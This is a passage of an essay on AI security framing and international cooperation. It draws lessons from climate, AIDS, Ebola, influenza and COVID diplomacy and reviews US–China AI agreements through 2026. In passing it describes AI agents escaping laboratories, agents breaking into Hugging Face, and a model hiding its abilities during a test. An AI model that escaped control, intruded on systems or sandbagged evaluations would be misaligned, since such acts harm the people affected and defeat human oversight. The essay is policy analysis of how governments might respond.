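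German scientists and charities talked mainly about poor people losing their water and livelihoods. Germany's army took little interest, while the foreign, environment and development ministries became more involved. The government adopted ambitious emission targets. In his later book-length study, *Overheated Security?* (2018), von Lucke also found that the German approach could portray people in poorer countries as helpless victims and justify telling them what to do.

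The effect of the framing itself is harder to establish. Germany already had an influential Green party and a strong environmental movement, which could explain both its talk of human security and its emission cuts. Its move away from nuclear power and fossil fuels was mainly a response to the Fukushima accident in 2011, although the security debate had made that move easier. Von Lucke and colleagues accept that national circumstances shape which framing succeeds. Their comparison shows convincingly that certain framings and policies occurred together, but four countries are too few to separate the effect of a framing from that of the people using it.

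The study also gives less support to risk language than one might expect. Corry used climate change as his test case for the difference between threats and risks, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells drew on this research when they recommended risk management for AI. Yet threat language remained dominant in Germany, the country that did most to cut emissions. Germany differed from the United States more clearly in whom it wanted to protect than in whether it spoke of threats or risks. Mexico is better evidence for risk language, since talk of risk there was compatible with ordinary politics, but even there speakers often mixed the two vocabularies.

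In Mexico and Turkey, much of the warning about climate change as a security threat came from foreigners. The British embassy and a London think tank ran a project on climate security in Mexico. The Mexican foreign ministry took it as criticism of its security policy and interference in its affairs, and the final report was withheld for six months. Turkish politicians suspected the West of double standards and treated a secure energy supply as a more important security issue than climate change.

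Such resistance can itself become a securitizing move. *Our way of life is not up for negotiation!* (Corry and McLaren, 2023) describes people who present measures against climate change, rather than climate change itself, as an existential threat to a way of life that depends on fossil fuels. Opponents of AI regulation make a similar argument when they warn that safety laws would let China win.

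Von Lucke concludes that securitizing the climate was worth the risk if people did it carefully. He judges it by whether it helps keep warming below two degrees and prevents suffering, and thinks a national security argument may have been the only way to restart the debate in the United States under George W. Bush. This is a reasonable case for using security arguments to get a subject onto the agenda, but it doesn't help much with the next step, because the Americans who listened mostly acted on the part about defence.

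### AIDS, Ebola and the help that fear can buy

Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, brought AIDS before the Security Council in January 2000. That July the Council passed resolution 1308, which warned that the pandemic, if unchecked, could endanger stability and security. Scholars often describe this as the moment AIDS was securitized. But the resolution dealt largely with peacekeepers, and the training and voluntary testing it encouraged for them were not extraordinary measures.

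The political scientist Stefan Elbe argued for recognising AIDS as a security issue, which he thought would give a fuller picture of the pandemic and bring a response that matched its size. Soldiers were also at high risk of infection and likely to spread the virus, so armies could help to slow it.

In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe weighed the benefits of treating the disease as a security threat against the dangers. Security language could bring money and attention, but it could also hand the response to armies and intelligence agencies able to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might treat their soldiers and elites first, arguing that the state depended on them. Donors who gave out of fear for themselves might give only where they felt threatened. Portraying the illness as an overwhelming danger could also undo years of work to reduce its stigma. Elbe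 concluded that securitization theory could describe this dilemma but not resolve it.

New funding did follow the framing of AIDS as a security threat. Governments founded the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and a year later President Bush promised $15 billion over five years for what became PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme. However, Bush presented it to Congress as "a work of mercy", and religious groups were among its strongest supporters. The programme lasted for over two decades, far longer than most security scares. Fear was one motive among several, so PEPFAR is weak evidence that securitization raised the money. It also suggests that security talk doesn't always drive out altruism.

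Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, consider reserving the security label for diseases that spread rapidly, because emergency measures can suspend people's rights and the label loses its force if people use it loosely. But such a rule would exclude HIV, which has slowly killed tens of millions of people.

The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa easily passes the test used for Bletchley, because governments accepted the threat and sent soldiers in response. In September 2014 the UN Security Council called the outbreak a threat to international peace and security in resolution 2177, which about 130 countries sponsored. The UN set up its first emergency health mission, and the United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to Liberia.

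The soldiers arrived late, though. The Americans built 11 treatment units in Liberia, and nine of them never received an Ebola patient because the outbreak there was already subsiding. The resolution had also asked countries to lift their travel restrictions, yet within six weeks Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries. Congress provided $5.4 billion for Ebola that December, but in 2016, when Americans had become more worried about Zika, the White House moved about $500 million of the remaining money to fight that virus.

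### Indonesia withholds a virus

Influenza led to a dispute over information that negotiators on AI would do well to study. It went roughly like this:

1. For decades, countries sent influenza samples free of charge to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories chose strains for vaccines, which companies then made and sold.
2. The bird flu virus H5N1 began infecting people in Indonesia in 2005. By the end of 2006 it had killed more people there than in any other country.
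3. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians would probably have been unable to afford it, or to get it in time.
4. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples. It claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory, citing the Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their genetic resources.
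5. WHO members began negotiating new rules that year. During the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, much as Supari had feared.
6. In May 2011 the members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries would share samples quickly, and manufacturers that received them would sign contracts promising something in return, such as donating at least a tenth of their pandemic vaccine. Companies would also pay about half of the laboratory network's running costs.

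Both sides had used the language of security. Holbrooke, by then out of government, co-wrote an article calling sovereignty over viruses an extremely dangerous idea, while Supari suggested that the United States might turn the samples into weapons. Neither accusation settled the dispute. The members reached agreement by treating the samples as something one side had and the other needed, and by putting in writing what would be given in return.

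Indonesia took a serious risk with other people's lives, because laboratories without fresh samples could have missed a change in the virus. But it also had a good argument, which nobody had paid much attention to until it stopped sending samples. The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, so there was no comparable agreement for the coronavirus that appeared eight years later.

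### COVID-19 and an unfinished agreement

In early 2020 governments closed borders, schools and businesses within weeks, and most of their citizens accepted it. The same sense of emergency worked against cooperation between countries. By April, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other supplies. Germany banned mask exports while Italy was asking its neighbours for help. The Security Council took until July to pass a resolution on the pandemic, partly because the United States and China argued over whether it should mention the WHO.

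Governments also put their own people first with vaccines. American administrations used the Defense Production Act, which Biden later used to require reports from AI companies, to give their own orders priority. India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, when infections at home soared. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, delivered less than half of the two billion doses it had planned for that year. Governments would probably have favored their own voters however they had described the pandemic, but declaring an emergency gave them legal powers to do so.

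Information sharing also suffered. A Chinese scientist published the virus's genome in January 2020 without official permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant, and other countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at detecting variants.

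WHO members began negotiating a treaty during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. It expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The United States, which was leaving WHO, did not take part. Manufacturers that joined the planned sharing system would aim to make 20 percent of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations.

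Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have also adopted an annex on sharing pathogens, which reopens the question Indonesia raised, this time for every disease with pandemic potential. They missed the first deadline and on 22 May 2026 gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July, African countries and the European Union proposed rival systems. Both included binding contracts but differed on where to keep samples and genetic data, who could pass them on, and when a company would start to owe something in return. More than 80 countries had already submitted draft contracts because they did not want to leave the terms for WHO to settle with manufacturers later.

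Delegates at the September session were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the original agreement's architects worried about the delay. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) had urged leaders to finish what the world "started". Some delegates told Ramakrishnan that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush. They had a point, since a poor country gives up its main leverage once it promises to share its samples. On 13 November, member states recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

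### What carries over to AI

Public attention fades before negotiators can finish their work. German interest in climate security declined after the failed Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, and the CIA closed its climate centre in 2012. Leaders dropped the Bletchley warning within fifteen months. The people alarmed by Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 may lose interest just as quickly, so the time to create an inspectorate or set its budget is while they are still worried.

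Shocks can start negotiations. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that spread in 2003, led to stronger international health rules two years later, and Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. But a shock doesn't settle what an agreement should contain. Five years after talks on a pandemic agreement began, negotiators still haven't finished the hardest part. An AI treaty that took as long would regulate models several generations old.

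Donors tend to fund work on the threats they themselves fear. The American and British AI institutes concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which frighten their own governments, while the countries that met in New Delhi asked for computing power and skills. A government that gets nothing it wants from a safety agreement has little reason to report problems, as Indonesia showed.

For the same reason, Omicron suggests that governments may hesitate to use the incident channel. A Chinese official who learned that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would have to consider whether reporting it would bring help or another round of export controls. An American official would have to consider whether Beijing would use the report against an American company. Any agreement should therefore protect countries that report promptly, perhaps by ruling out new trade restrictions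 based on the report alone.

### Where the comparison fails

| | Climate change | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits from the source of danger | Producers and users of fossil fuels | Hardly anyone | Developers, their customers and armed forces |
| Who usually detects it first | Scientists, mostly with public data | Doctors and public laboratories | The companies that build it |
| Measure of harm | Tonnes of carbon dioxide; degrees of warming | Infections and deaths | None agreed |

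The danger from AI differs from climate change and pandemics because it comes from something people compete to build. Nobody wants infections or carbon dioxide for their own sake, so a government would gladly accept a cheap way of avoiding either. A company that slows down its AI research gives up progress on the product itself. Military competition adds to the problem. Coal has military uses, but no country expects it to decide a war. AI models can help an army plan operations or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so a general gains more from a rival's restraint than from his own.

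Private ownership of AI changes how states can bargain over information. Indonesia could order its laboratories to stop sending virus samples, and WHO could negotiate with Indonesia. Companies hold most of the evidence about AI, so a treaty among states would need national laws compelling the companies to disclose it, at least to inspectors.

The comparison with a pathogen works better once a company has released a model's weights. Yang notes that Chinese models grew from a small minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February 2026 to a majority by September, and anyone can download many of them. Before release, a frontier model sits in a few guarded data centres. It doesn't spread by accident, as a new virus does, and its owner can usually switch it off, though the escapes of 2026 make that less certain.

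The biggest difference between AI risk and climate change may be that AI risk has no agreed measure. Climate negotiators disagree about who should cut emissions, but they can all count emissions in tonnes. AI risk has only proxies, such as the ones California uses, which are the number of operations used to train a model and, for a catastrophe, deaths and dollars of damage. Training operations are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and deaths can be counted only after the harm has happened.

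Even so, the health rules suggest a way to start without one. Officials must notify WHO within 24 hours if an outbreak meets any two of four conditions: its effects are serious, it is unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Bessent and He could agree on a similar list for AI incidents without first agreeing on how likely AI is to destroy humanity. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met at least two of the conditions, because it was unexpected and could have spread abroad. A model that hid its abilities during a test might meet only the condition of being unexpected, so it would go unreported if the health criteria were copied unchanged.

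## Does treating AI as a security issue help states cooperate?

In early September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). About two weeks later the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. The alarm about China may have made that agreement harder or easier to reach, or had no effect on it.

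### Four claims that could fail

Supporters of each answer often state it in a way that no event could contradict. For example, a campaigner who thinks shared fear leads to cooperation can explain a disappointing summit by saying that people were not frightened enough. The table states each claim so that events could count against it.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
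| Shared danger produces agreements | Governments agree more often, and to more, after describing AI as a danger to everyone | They agree just as much without such language, or use it and agree to nothing |
| Rivalry blocks agreements | Governments that treat each other as the threat do not reach agreements | They reach agreements while still doing so |
| Rivalry produces narrow agreements | Rivals agree on ways to avoid accidents, misunderstandings and misuse by outsiders | A frightening incident leads to no such agreement |
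| Framing follows interests | Words and agreements change together when interests change, and changing only the words does nothing | People with the same interests decide differently after hearing different words |

The idea that rivalry can produce agreements comes from the Cold War. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies who both want to make war less likely and less destructive. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which was working by the end of August. In 1972 they also agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing and colliding with each other, and neither agreement required them to trust each other or give up weapons.

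### What governments agreed between 2023 and 2026

The table below lists the main acts of cooperation. The framing column shows the language governments mostly used at the time, and some entries are debatable.

| Date | Item | Framing | Binding? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Shared danger | No | Partly, through a scientific report and voluntary tests |
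| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | Shared risk between rivals | No | Yes, six months later |
| March and July 2024 | Two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Development and trustworthy AI | No | Left to each government |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Shared risk, with mutual accusations | No | One meeting |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit and company commitments | Shared danger | No | Many companies published safety frameworks |
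| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Shared risk, among friendly governments | No | Yes, with joint tests |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons | Nuclear stability between rivals | No | Outsiders cannot check |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Opportunity | No | Partly; Britain and the United States refused to sign |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Science and development | No | Panel appointed in February 2026 |
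| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Opportunity | No | Voluntary projects |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to AI talks in Beijing | Rivalry and misuse by outsiders | No | First session in September |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Shared risk and rivalry | No | Procedures not public by mid-November |
| November 2026 | US–China pledge on military AI | Shared risk and rivalry | No, spoken | No announced mechanism |

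Nothing in the table is legally binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but it deals with human rights and does not require governments to apply it to national security. The table can therefore help explain why governments start talking, but it contains no successful negotiation over limits on AI.

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to AI talks when they met in Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. In Geneva on 14 May 2024, White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation and that they did not expect a joint statement.

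The American and Chinese governments published separate accounts of their talks. Both described the discussion as constructive, but the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected firmly to American restrictions. The two governments did not announce a date for another round and held none before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022. Two months before Lima, at a conference in Seoul, about 60 governments had endorsed a document on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the document, so in Lima it agreed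 with its main rival on a principle it had declined to endorse as part of a longer international text.

Both leaders gave up very little in the Lima statement, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. It did not define "control", and it left both countries free to use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets. An officer with five minutes to decide might simply follow the AI's recommendation. Even so, it was the first time the two presidents had made this commitment, and they made it when other nuclear diplomacy had stalled. China had suspended its arms control talks with the United States that July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

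### Institutes that could work together

Friendly governments did more practical work. Ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Kenya was the only African member, and China did not join.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a trial to see whether different laboratories would get the same results from the same tests. Several members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, performance in different languages and a tendency to make things up. Because anyone could download Llama, nobody had to reveal a secret. Later exercises tested AI agents. The American and British institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, but those two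 governments had shared intelligence for about 80 years.

The network survived after its name lost political support. In December 2025 its members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work on comparing tests continued under a US administration that disliked most international bodies, probably because the work was technical and cheap and committed nobody to a rule.

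Experts in China and the United States already had many of the same fears. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and leading scientists in the two countries, and experts on both sides worried about intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. One Chinese technical standard included a warning to companies about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements about extreme risks, so the collection cannot show how common these fears were. But it does show that China had experts who took the danger seriously, so a lack of them does not explain its absence from the network.

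### The UN's panel and dialogue

At the United Nations, governments reached agreement on AI by talking mostly about development. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with China among its sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, with American support. The two rivals could support both resolutions because neither limited what they could build.

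In September 2024 UN members called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular international discussion. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 and limited them to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two from any one country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It summarizes the evidence every year but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

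The United States soon turned against the project. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although the panel can only summarize research. Keeping military questions out of the UN bodies helped attract wide support, but it did not keep the support of the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies.

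### Shared danger

Several important steps toward cooperation came after alarm about a danger to everyone. The Woodside meeting took place two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and the incident channel came about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In 2025, when heads of government said least about catastrophe, the United States and China reached no new agreement on the dangers of AI.

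However, governments have also reached agreements without describing AI as a shared danger. The two UN resolutions of 2024 and the New Delhi declaration had the support of far more countries than the Bletchley declaration did. Describing AI as a shared danger seems to affect what governments discuss more than whether they can agree. It gave them a reason to discuss loss of control, which the Paris and New Delhi declarations left out.

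Stronger language did not lead to stronger commitments either. In September 2026, well-known researchers were saying that AI might kill everyone within a decade, and the American and Chinese governments responded with a dialogue and a telephone line. There is therefore weak evidence that treating AI as a security issue helps states start talks, and almost none that it leads them to accept restraints. Researchers found a similar pattern with climate declarations, which committed governments to little.

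### Rivalry as an obstacle

Rivalry does not always block agreements, since the ledger has American–Chinese entries even though the rivalry never stopped. The United States tightened its chip controls four weeks before Woodside, two weeks after Lima and three days before Shenzhen. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), but he later took charge of arranging the incident channel.

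A milder version of the claim is that rivalry weakens agreements without preventing them. Abiri argues that because everyone praises responsible AI while racing for the lead, governments end up with constraints that are "deferred, diluted, or displaced". This fits the first meeting in Geneva, where each side used part of the time to complain about the other, and the failure to hold a second round.

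Almost any agreement looks weak compared with a hypothetical treaty, so a fairer comparison is with agreements between governments that are not rivals. The institutes' network consisted of friendly governments and also produced no binding rules, so rivalry cannot be the only reason agreements are voluntary. But these governments did test models together, and the United States and Britain sometimes did so before release, whereas the United States and China had only announced that they expected to compare methods. Rivalry probably limits how much governments show each other, even when it doesn't stop them from talking.

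### Rivalry as a reason to talk

The United States and China agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, a channel for incidents, and human involvement in major military operations. These subjects are close to what Schelling and Halperin would have expected. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at the Beijing summit the two countries also planned a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists. None of these agreements required either country to build a weaker model.

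Bessent told CNBC during the Beijing summit that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. This is plausible, since a country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader. But an official who wants to stay ahead would also say this, and China had already agreed to talks under Biden. Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November is better evidence that the rivalry gives the two countries a reason to talk. He said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

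However, the comparison with the Cold War makes the AI incident channel look more developed than it is. The 1963 hotline agreement had an annex specifying the cables and machines, and the line was working ten weeks later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that almost eight weeks after Washington and Beijing agreed on the AI channel, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A missile launch is easier to define than an AI incident, but there is still much better evidence that rivals choose narrow subjects for cooperation than that their agreements have worked in practice.

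### Interests, and four things that changed at once

Perhaps governments cooperate when it suits them and choose how to justify it afterwards. Bessent, for example, used both framings in the same year, warning in September about China winning and in November about shared risks. He gave the November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes contact between the two countries. His audience clearly affected his language, so his words are a poor guide to what his government would do next.

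Trade is another possible explanation. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same negotiators were discussing tariffs and an investment council. The American summary of the September summit listed the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese plans to import American coal. If the presidents mainly wanted a friendly summit, a vague agreement on AI was easy to add. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. On that view, the AI talks stay vague because the subject is hard, whether or not anyone calls it a security issue.

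Four changes make the ledger difficult to interpret:

- **A new president.** Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and abandoned much of Biden's approach to AI.
- **DeepSeek.** On the same day, this Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the price. American politicians could now say that China had nearly caught up.
- **Trade.** The two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent in April 2025 and reached a truce at Busan that October.
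- **Stronger models.** Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

The first two changes happened on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which of them reduced American interest in cooperation. The later changes are easier to separate because Trump was president throughout. The Busan truce had lasted just over five months without an AI dialogue when Anthropic announced Mythos, and American officials proposed a regular channel within weeks. This suggests that Mythos mattered more than the truce, though the truce may have made the proposal possible.

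Even this comparison cannot separate the effect of Mythos's capabilities from the effect of how Anthropic described them. Mythos changed what attackers could do, and Anthropic presented it to the government as a danger. Officials might have reacted the same way to a dry technical memo. But governments learn what their interests are partly from the people who describe a danger to them, so framing can still matter even if interests explain the reaction.

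### What experiments on the public found

An experiment can change the words while leaving everything else the same. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), using a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. Everyone read that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Three groups, chosen at random, then read a short news article, while a fourth read nothing more:

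1. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
2. Another quoted Elon Musk, and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
3. The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard with China to avoid the dangers, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. None of the articles clearly increased support for cooperation.

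People on average weakly agreed with both working with China and developing more military AI. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. Most participants apparently did not see the two as alternatives, which challenges the view that the public must choose between racing and cooperating.

The experiment gives limited support to the view that framing has little effect. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the study could not measure the effect of hearing about rivalry for the first time. A short article is also much weaker than months of news coverage, and the study took place in 2018, before ChatGPT was released. The Hawking article did no better than the others at encouraging cooperation, so appealing to humanity as a whole may not add much to a warning about war.

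More recently, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured preferences about AI regulation in several countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety to innovation, while those who generally favoured international cooperation were more supportive of international rules.

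These results compare different people, so they cannot show that a frightening speech would change anyone's mind. They do suggest a problem for campaigners who hope that fear of AI alone will create support for a treaty, because someone can want strict safety rules and still want their own government to write them. The publics of the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, were also the least enthusiastic, although Trump and Xi did not need a popular vote to set up a channel.

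### Secrecy

Security framing can also affect cooperation by making states more secretive. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that many agreements fail because inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that they make the inspected country easier to attack. Suppose country A promises country B that it will burn less coal. B's inspectors need to visit the power station to check, but they also learn where to bomb it to cut A's power. A might refuse the visit even if it intends to keep its promise, and B would then suspect it of cheating.

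The same problem arises with AI. The table gives four examples.

| Task | What the other side needs to know | What officials want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Check a limit on training | Where the chips are and what they were used for | The location of data centres and the design of models |
| Respond to an escaped agent | What it is doing and how to stop it | How it got out and which defences failed |
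| Compare safety tests | The questions and the scores | Details that would help someone build a weapon |
| Confirm human control of nuclear weapons | How an order reaches the people who launch | The workings of the command system |

Some of this conflict has technical solutions. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed a way to verify limits on large training runs while keeping most details of a model private:

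1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps enough information about the training run to prove to inspectors how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can quietly build up a large stock that inspectors don't know about.

American export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to acquire chips through intermediaries and to conceal how many they have. Rules meant to deny China computing power could therefore make that power harder to count later, when a treaty might require it. But American officials have also learned a great deal about who buys chips from running the licensing system, and an inspectorate could use that experience.

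Classification makes incident reports harder to share. Since 2024, American agencies have been developing secret tests for nuclear, chemical and cyber dangers. An American official who learned from such a test that a model could attack power grids might be unable to tell a Chinese counterpart how the United States knew. China's commerce and science ministries have also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries said they would still allow normal exchanges, but they used a shared danger to justify giving foreigners less access. Chinese engineers may hesitate to discuss safety methods closely related to a controlled technology.

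Secrecy doesn't always prevent agreement. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a promise he would have found much harder to make publicly. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that states share more intelligence with international bodies that can keep it confidential. Governments could similarly give an AI inspectorate details they would not publish, but they would first have to create one that could protect that information.

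Some former officials think that talks are worthwhile even if neither side reveals much willingly. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". Chow reports that Chu asked whether Americans wanted to be cut off from learning about China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. She is right that meetings can be informative, since negotiators learn which questions the other side can answer, which experts it sends and which subjects make it nervous. Better information might also prevent a mistake like the Cold War belief in a "missile gap" that did not exist.

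Chu's argument for talking has a drawback. If each government attends to find weaknesses it can exploit, the other has good reason to send diplomats who know little and say little. Melanie Hart, another former official, described China's behaviour in the Biden-era talks similarly. Chu's argument would probably persuade a sceptical congressman, but it would make a Chinese delegate who read it more careful. The evidence that secrecy limits AI agreements is moderate. The reasoning is sound and the history of arms control supports it, but the United States and China have not yet tried to negotiate inspections of AI, so no failure of such negotiations can be attributed to secrecy.

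### Grading the evidence

| Claim | Grade | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger produces agreements | Weak | Rivals accept a limit on AI after warnings of catastrophe, with no trade deal alongside | Another wave of alarm leads only to more talks |
| Rivalry blocks agreements | Contradicted for talks and pledges; moderate for inspections and limits | AI talks collapse after new chip controls while other relations stay calm | The two countries allow inspections while the controls remain |
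| Rivalry produces narrow agreements | Moderate | Officials use the channel in a real incident and it helps | It still has no known staff or procedures a year after the summit |
| Framing follows interests | Moderate | AI talks rise and fall with trade relations, whatever leaders say about danger | Experiments with officials show that wording alone changes what they accept |

The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027, which could provide an early test of whether trade or shared danger keeps their officials talking about AI. If the truce lapses and the AI talks continue, trade was not what sustained them. If the talks stop too, the shared danger probably mattered less than the speeches of 2026 implied. An extension would be better for both economies, but it would leave the two explanations as hard to separate as before.
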